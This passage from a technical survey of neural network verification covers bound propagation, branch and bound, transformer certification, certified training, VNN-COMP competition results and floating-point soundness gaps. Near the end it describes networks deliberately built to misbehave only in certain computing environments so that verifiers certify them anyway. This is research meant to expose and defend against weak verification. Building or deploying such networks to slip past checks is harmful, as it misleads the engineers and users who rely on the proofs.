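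Another option, which takes more computation, is to keep both lower limits, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$, and solve the whole problem with a linear programming solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that CROWN is a fast, greedy way to solve such a linear program approximately. The average of the two lower limits is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z/2$, the line that gave the exact answer for $w$. But even the full linear program gives 0.5 for $g$, because it still describes each node separately.

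### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers push a whole set of values forward through the network. A zonotope describes the set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without any error. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new coefficient $e$ to cover the uncertainty. For an input between −1 and 1,

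$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac14 + \tfrac{e}{4} \quad \text{for some } e \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

In the toy network $y$, the two $x/2$ terms cancel and leave $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{e_1}{4} + \tfrac{e_2}{4}$, which lies between 0 and 1, the exact range. But for the single node ReLU(x), the formula gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is looser than the bound of 0 from interval propagation. A verifier can run both methods and keep the tighter bound.

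A star set also has a centre, vectors and coefficients, but it allows any linear constraints on the coefficients. It can therefore describe a ReLU exactly by splitting into two stars, one for the inputs where the node is positive and one for the rest. Alternatively, a single star can bound the ReLU with the same upper line and two lower limits as the linear program. Computing a bound from a star set requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope requires only a sum.

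*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that use each type of set. CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV rely on star sets. NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse approximation, then a finer one, and finally the exact method.

### Branch and bound

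When the bounds are too loose to prove a specification, a branch-and-bound verifier divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. It can divide the box of inputs, which works well when the network has few inputs, or it can pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears. The verifier discards every part for which the bound proves the specification, then searches each remaining part for counterexamples and divides it again.

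Splitting one node often makes others stable. In $g$, assuming that the first node's input is positive also makes the second stable. To use such an assumption in bound propagation, β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of $z$ from the function $f$. When $z \ge 0$, $f - \beta z$ is never larger than $f$ for any $\beta \ge 0$, so a lower bound on $f - \beta z$ is also a lower bound on $f$. The verifier can then search for the best $\beta$ as it does for the slopes.

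After enough splits, every node is stable and linear programming can make the bounds exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, though, the verifier has to check every combination of on and off ReLUs, and the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The method is practical only if the verifier can discard large groups of combinations early, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that this depends on which node the verifier splits next.

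### Exact encodings for general solvers

A verifier can also describe the network exactly and pass it to a general-purpose solver. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, accept a ReLU as an if-then-else statement: if $z \ge 0$ then $h = z$, else $h = 0$. Mixed-integer solvers need inequalities, plus a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-b), \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

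The second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$ when $b = 1$, and the first and third force $h = 0$ when $b = 0$. The verifier adds the input constraints and the negation of the specification. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the specification holds.

Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting $b$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $b$ from the inequalities gives $h \le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, which is CROWN's upper line. The solver then runs branch and bound, fixing the binary variables one at a time.

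Good values of $l$ and $u$ therefore matter even for an exact method. Suppose the modeller doesn't know them and writes −1,000 and 1,000 for a node whose input lies between −1 and 1. The encoding is still correct, but at $z = 0$ the solver's first approximation allows $h$ to be as high as 500 instead of 0.5. Katz and colleagues used a "very large" constant of this kind when they tested general-purpose solvers. They found that such approaches work only for very small networks, because the solver has to go through a huge number of on-off combinations.

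The program Reluplex delays splitting ReLU nodes. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a node's input and output values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a node into two cases only if that node keeps needing repairs. Many nodes never had to be split.

Current tools combine these ideas. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from SMT solvers. When a combination of on and off nodes leads to a contradiction, it records the reason so that it doesn't explore similar combinations again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer solver, with $l$ and $u$ from α-CROWN.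 It tightens its bounds further with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the approximation may not. For $g$, a cutting plane that requires the first node to be no larger than the second would lower the bound from 0.5 to 0 without splitting.

### Why no complete verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that a network can represent a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether all of them can be satisfied by setting each letter to true or false. No known algorithm does this quickly for every list.

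The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - a - b - (1-c)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The output is the sum over all the clauses. With 100 clauses, the specification "the output never reaches 100" fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

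The inputs must not take values in between, such as 0.5, which would make A and "not A" both half true. The original proof added nodes to prevent this, but they don't work. With a tolerance of 0.01, they accept an input of 0.02. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof with a V-shaped function like the toy network's:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{only if } x = 0 \text{ or } x = 1.$$

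They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that verification is in NP. Given which ReLUs are on and which are off, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even if the network has only one hidden layer, or if its weights and biases can take only three different values. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Fast incomplete verifiers therefore can't guarantee that their bounds will always be close to the true values.

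NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks and specifications, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. If bound propagation shows that 280 of the 300 ReLUs are stable for the given inputs, at most $2^{20}$ combinations remain, so the verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs. Small input regions tend to leave few ReLUs unstable, which is one reason local robustness is often easier to prove than a specification that covers a wide range of inputs.

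Having few inputs also helps, but less when the network has many layers. A network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden layers of at most $n$ nodes has at most on the order of $n^{kd}$ linear pieces. For five inputs and a single hidden layer of 50 nodes, this bound is about 300 million pieces, which a computer could check one by one. For ACAS Xu, which has six such layers, it is about $10^{51}$. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no algorithm is fundamentally faster in the worst case than going through the pieces.

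### Transformers

Language models use attention, which is harder to bound than ReLU. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by every token's key to get scores $s_j$, and the output is a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The weights $a_j$ are computed from the scores by a formula called softmax. If the values are fixed numbers and each score can vary within its own interval, the exact maximum of the weighted sum is easy to find. It occurs when the scores of the tokens with the largest values are at their upper limits and all the others are at their lower limits, so the verifier only has to try each possible cutoff between the two groups. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that this is the tightest sound bound that the score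 intervals alone allow. With this bound added, a CROWN-style verifier proved robustness for more images on small attention models.

The main obstacle to certifying attention is the multiplication of queries by keys, according to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026). Finding the worst output of a single attention head is NP-hard even if only the current token and one other can vary, each within a box. If the score between the two tokens can vary by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP.

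If the query is fixed, however, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case quickly. It also handles lists of possible substitutions, even for the query's own token. Ten words with five options each give almost 10 million possible texts, but the method computes only a few hundred scores.

For the remaining cases, Ataei developed an approximate bound that accounts for how the scores and values vary together. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, an early language model, it was tighter than the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results cover one head at a time, and carrying the bounds through 12 layers of heads and other components would add error at each step.

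Questions about all possible texts are harder still. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any text leads a transformer to a given output. They prove that no algorithm can always answer correctly for an idealised transformer that reads texts of any length. If the length of the text is limited, or the transformer uses numbers of a fixed size, an algorithm exists, but it may take impractically long.

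*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives part of the reason. It studies a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. A small transformer of this kind can count up to $2^{2^N}$, where $N$ grows with its size, so the shortest text that triggers some output may be about that long. At $N = 6$, this is more than $10^{19}$ symbols. A deployed model's maximum text length excludes such cases, but there are still far too many texts within the limit to check.

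### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change. If $K$ is such a constant, then for any two inputs,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le K \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin $m$. With ordinary Euclidean distance, changing the input by $\varepsilon$ can reduce the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}K\varepsilon$. The decision therefore stays the same for every input closer than

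$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

With a margin of 0.6 and $K = 1$, this distance is about 0.42. Once $K$ is known, proving local robustness for a new input takes only one pass through the network, so a device could do it for every input it receives while operating.

The simplest way to find a valid $K$ is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch its input. For the toy network $y$, each of the two layers can stretch by $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, although |x| is never steeper than 1. If every pair of layers in a 20-layer network caused the same twofold overestimate, the bound would be about 1,000 times too high, and the distances it guarantees would be about 1,000 times too small.

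LipSDP gets tighter values by analysing all the layers together, using the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For the toy network it gives exactly 1. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe difficulties in scaling it to deep and wide networks. Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

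Designers can avoid the calculation by building the network from layers that never stretch their input, for example with orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect it. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks, which at first were much less expressive than ordinary ones. The largest now have 1 to 2 billion parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and raised the share of images with a correct and provably stable answer by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

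### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make the network easier to verify. It uses a verifier to calculate an upper bound on the error over all small changes to each example, and reduces that bound, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. The verifier's bounds are tight for the resulting weights.

Although interval propagation gives the loosest bounds, networks trained with it have generally turned out better than those trained with linear bounds. Researchers attribute this to the training objective, which under tighter methods can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly.

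Pure interval training restricts the network heavily, so recent methods relax it. SABR searches for a damaging change to the image and applies interval propagation only to a small box around the changed image. MTL-IBP combines the interval bound on the error with the error under the most damaging change found. Neither training objective is a sound bound, but the final guarantee doesn't depend on them, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

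Mao and colleagues compared these methods on one network design, using the same verifier and careful tuning. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives the network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
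|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% of full brightness | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 30% of full brightness | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2 of 255 levels | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet (200 types of object) | 1 of 255 levels | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

These guarantees lower accuracy slightly for digits and greatly for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against changes of 8 levels, which are barely visible, lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 37 percentage points and covers only about a third of the test set. Each guarantee applies only to the test image it was proved for, so a new image needs its own proof.

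Robustness itself doesn't account for all of this loss. Mao and colleagues also trained networks against simulated attacks, without using a verifier. For changes of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, one of these networks classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly and withstood strong attacks on 72.4%, better than the certified network on both measures. But the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The network may be more robust than the certified one, but an engineer who needs a proof can't rely on that. For the certified network, attacks failed on 67.7% of images, so its true robustness lies between 64.4% and 67.7%.

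Comparing single results can mislead, because each training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched these settings automatically and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. The search found better networks than many of the published ones, which had been poorly tuned. Older methods also improved with tuning, so recent progress looks smaller than originally claimed, especially for larger changes to the image. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

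## What neural network verifiers have proved

Katz and colleagues published their ten specifications for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, and developers still use them to compare verifiers. Most describe one kind of encounter and require or forbid an advisory. For example, the network must advise a sharp right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. The first four specifications apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems.

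In 2017, answering one of these questions took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, each tool had 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues report that 139 of the answers were proofs and 47 were counterexamples. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 questions.

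Faster hardware probably accounts for some of the speed-up, but the methods matter too. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither settles the question. It ran on a computer that costs about the same to rent, but answered only 92 of the 186 questions because it never splits a problem into parts.

The totals of 47 counterexamples and 139 proofs do not measure how safe ACAS Xu is. Some of the counterexamples violate the specification that Katz and colleagues came to see as a poor one, and the proofs cover only the encounters that the ten specifications describe.

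### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, usually with a total time limit of six hours. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on them. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

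The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

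Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 2,575 regular-track instances, 1,493 of them by proof. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,373 regular-track instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

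The two years' totals aren't directly comparable, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. One easy benchmark of small text classifiers also raised the 94% figure. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances in that benchmark and 91% of the rest.

Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. An engineer who needs a proof therefore depends much more on advanced methods than one looking for faults.

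### The benchmarks that remain hard

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
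| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 207 involve networks that process or generate images. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, account for 77. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but no other tool reported more than 123. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can't reliably reveal false claims of proof.

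Size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, which range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. The changes were probably small enough to leave most of the ReLUs stable. No tool proved any instance for the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are mostly 1 or −1.

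Several benchmarks exclude the images that plain CROWN could settle, so these results don't show what share of ordinary images a verifier can handle. A test by one benchmark proposer gives a better indication. It ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with certified training, using 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier failed to finish on 5% of the images.

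The failures were most common for a widened CIFAR-10 network, and they make it hard to tell whether widening helped:

| CIFAR-10 network, changes of up to 2 levels | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although the verifier proved less about it.

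### How large the networks are

Apart from VGG-16, most of the image networks in the competition are far smaller than those in everyday use. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. By comparison, the widely used ViT-Base has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

The competition's YOLO detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A common input size for such detectors is 640 by 640, about 150 times as many pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances for this detector, but the specification is weak. It requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence, so the detector could meet it while also reporting objects that aren't there.

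Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Bound propagation normally keeps the weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran CROWN, a bound propagation method, on a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights. The weights took up about 4 GB, but peak memory use was almost 27 GB. Dividing the work between two processors halved the peak on each.

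In deeper networks, this division required interval propagation for some nodes, which made the bounds much looser. A second method, storing the weights in pieces and reassembling each layer only when the calculation reached it, cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN took up more memory than the weights, which limits how much memory dividing the weights can save.

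Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, such as LipNeXt, are the main exception to these limits, but their designers must choose every layer to suit the proof. An engineer with an existing detector would have to replace it to get the same guarantee.

### Language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026) say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They instead worked layer by layer, bounding how far a simplified, easier-to-interpret copy of each layer can differ from the original. They got the set of inputs for each layer by running reworded sentences through the model, rather than by propagating a set of inputs from the first layer onwards.

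The largest result for a whole language model appears to come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They checked whether the most likely next token of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, stays the same when every number in the input tokens' vectors can change by up to 0.002. In 45 of 50 texts, the top token stayed ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens, and in 20 of the texts it stayed ahead of the entire vocabulary of about 50,000.

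These results are not quite proofs, because the method treats the model as linear near the input and estimates the resulting error from samples. Zhang and colleagues doubled this estimate for safety, and attacks found no counterexample to any certificate. The researchers also have an error bound that doesn't rely on sampling, but it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate on a small test model. Far fewer of the 20 texts would probably pass with that bound.

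The allowed changes are also very small. By the team's calibration, 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word. Ataei's bounds for single attention heads have a similar limitation. When each token's vector could move by 0.2% of its length, every bound was accurate to within 10% of the output's range. When the vectors could move by 1%, 94% of the cases fell into a region where every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads.

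Many language models in use are far larger than GPT-2 small. The 8-billion-parameter model that Kubwimana and Huang ran on a computer for robots is about 65 times as large.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of texts, such as all those that fit a formal pattern.

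Some methods work on state-of-the-art models, but they prove narrower results. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The bound doesn't apply if the prompt is reworded.

### Proofs around single images

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness around chosen test images. For example, a verifier might prove that a network's decision stays the same when every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by at most 1 on its scale of 0 to 255. The image has 3,072 such values, so the proof covers up to $3^{3072}$ images, which is about one in $10^{5932}$ of all possible images of that size. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would raise this to about one in $10^{5928}$.

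This comparison exaggerates the gap, because nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. But real photographs fall outside the proofs too. If the camera moves slightly or the light changes, many pixels usually change by more than one level. The MetaRoom benchmark tests camera movement, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

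A verifier that may need 100 seconds per image is too slow to check new images in a moving car, though a Lipschitz network can be checked quickly enough. In both cases the proof shows that the decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If a network mistakes a white lorry for the sky and is locally robust at that image, it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

Some researchers therefore try to prove global robustness, which covers all inputs instead of only those near a test image. A useful classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog, so definitions of global robustness need to make an exception for borderline inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes to proving global robustness.

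### Specifications for perception and control

An engineer can specify ACAS Xu's behaviour because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is harder to specify the behaviour of a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, because its inputs are pixel values and nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a pedestrian, which is largely why a network is used.

One way around this is to let a second network define the images. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator, for every combination of the five inputs within small ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances, refuted 12 and left one open.

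Such a specification has a physical meaning, unlike a limit on pixel changes. It also has few inputs, so verifiers can handle networks with up to 68 million parameters. But the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and testing is still needed to show that these resemble what the camera will record.

Proofs about text classifiers have the same difficulty. The competition's text classifiers have to recognise, for example, when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained these lists. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. More than 60% of these instances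 had counterexamples, though a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, study classifiers that screen prompts for language models, and argue that "harmful behaviour" has no natural specification in terms of text. They draw a region around the classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts, and check whether the classifier flags every point in that region. The check is exact and fast, but it doesn't cover harmful prompts whose representations fall outside the region.

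Even a clear and seemingly reasonable specification for text may be too strict for a model to meet. One such specification requires the predicted next word to stay the same when a synonym replaces one word in the prompt, but Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's prediction changed in 21% of such cases.

Other tasks are easier to specify because the right answer comes from outside the network. A database can use a network to predict where a record is stored, and the true position of every record is known. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances of a benchmark that includes such networks, some with tens of millions of parameters. In another benchmark, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the specification limits how far a prediction may violate the grid's physical constraints. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances and refuted 6. These proofs are still local, since each covers only loads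 near a chosen pattern of demand.

A specification for a small control network can cover its whole range of operation. The cersyve benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and include a model of the system they control. The specification applies to every state within fixed limits, so no one has to choose test points. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving that the specification holds in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

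Proofs about networks like these aren't limited to the surroundings of test points, but the networks do depend on receiving the correct state. If a camera and a perception network supply the distance to an obstacle, a proof about the controller protects the vehicle only when that distance is accurate enough.

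## Where the verified network and the deployed program differ

Almost all the proofs described so far are about the mathematical network, in which every sum and product is exact. The deployed program keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so its output usually differs slightly from $f(x)$. A proof that $f(x)$ lies in the acceptable set $Y$ therefore doesn't show that the program's output does too.

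The difference is often small. For one ACAS Xu network, the outputs of ACETONE's C code and Keras differed by at most 0.0046 in tests. If no input produces a larger difference, and a verifier has proved that the right advisory always beats the next best by at least 0.01, the rounding can't change the advice, but it could if the proven margin were only 0.001.

### Rounding and the order of operations

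A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format has 53 such digits, so just above $2^{53}$ it can represent only even numbers, and $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In the 32-bit format, which most machine learning software uses by default, the same thing happens at $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Some accelerators use a 16-bit format called BFloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. If the accelerator also adds in that format, 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0.

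A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads and then adds up their partial results. The order of addition can depend on which thread finishes first, so the same program can give slightly different outputs for the same input on two runs. The order can also depend on the software library and on how many inputs the program processes at once.

Rounding can break a property even when the order of operations never changes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(|x|+1)$. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. This happens because 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. The larger input is three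 of the smaller steps above 15, but the denominator rounds to four of those steps above 16, so the quotient falls.

### Why sound bounds can miss the device's output

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. For $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, the addition gives an interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 2$, and the subtraction leaves one from 0 to 2. For $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1.

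Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1, so both are sound for the mathematical network. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the device in the first, the device outputs 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would also give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that if the device may add in any order, some sums have a computed result outside the interval that the verifier gets from its own order. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the most extreme result. The researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard, as a very similar problem is. CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness as interval arithmetic, since for a sum of constants they reduce to it or to a slightly wider version of it.

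The proof also shows that interval bounds cover the device's output if the device always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

### Networks that react to their environment

To see whether real verifiers have this weakness, Szász and colleagues altered a small network that reads handwritten digits. The altered versions behaved normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others, depending on the number format or the order of addition. Accuracy was 98.11% when they behaved normally and 0.11% when they did not. One version, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, behaved normally when given images in groups of ten but gave wrong answers when given them one at a time.

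The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier that covered every environment would have certified none of those images. In the table, "missed" means that the verifier certified at least one.

| Verifier | Reacts to number format | Reacts to order (easiest to detect) | Reacts to order (harder) | Reacts to order (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
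| MN-BaB | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| DeepZ | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |

β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, gave the same results in all three set-ups tested. Szász and colleagues put the four successes in the "harder" column down to luck. Those verifiers may use wider intervals, or may happen to add in an order that covers the bad output.

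The last column is weaker evidence than the others, because none of the eight environments in the experiment triggered the hardest network. The researchers argue that a verifier should detect that network anyway, since listing every order a complex system might use is very hard, but an engineer who controls the order could reasonably disagree.

Earlier attacks were narrower. Jia and Rinard's 2021 attack works only if the verifier and the device use different precision. Zombori and colleagues' attack, from the same year, exploits rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. It still worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly when Szász and colleagues tried it.

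Somebody has to build networks like these on purpose, so an engineer is unlikely to end up with one by training in-house and has more reason to worry when buying from a supplier. Ordinary rounding may matter too. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which changing the order of operations was enough to create inputs that a network misclassifies.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

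Rounding also caused unintended problems in the 2025 verification competition. The organisers found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tools' answers were the same both times, but the number counted as incorrect differed.

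| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The whole increase for CORA and NeuralSAT comes from one benchmark, SoundnessBench. Its designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 instances where standard attacks rarely find it, so any claim of proof is false. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT claimed 12. All 30 earned points under the strict rule but counted as errors with the tolerance. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had also designed the benchmark.

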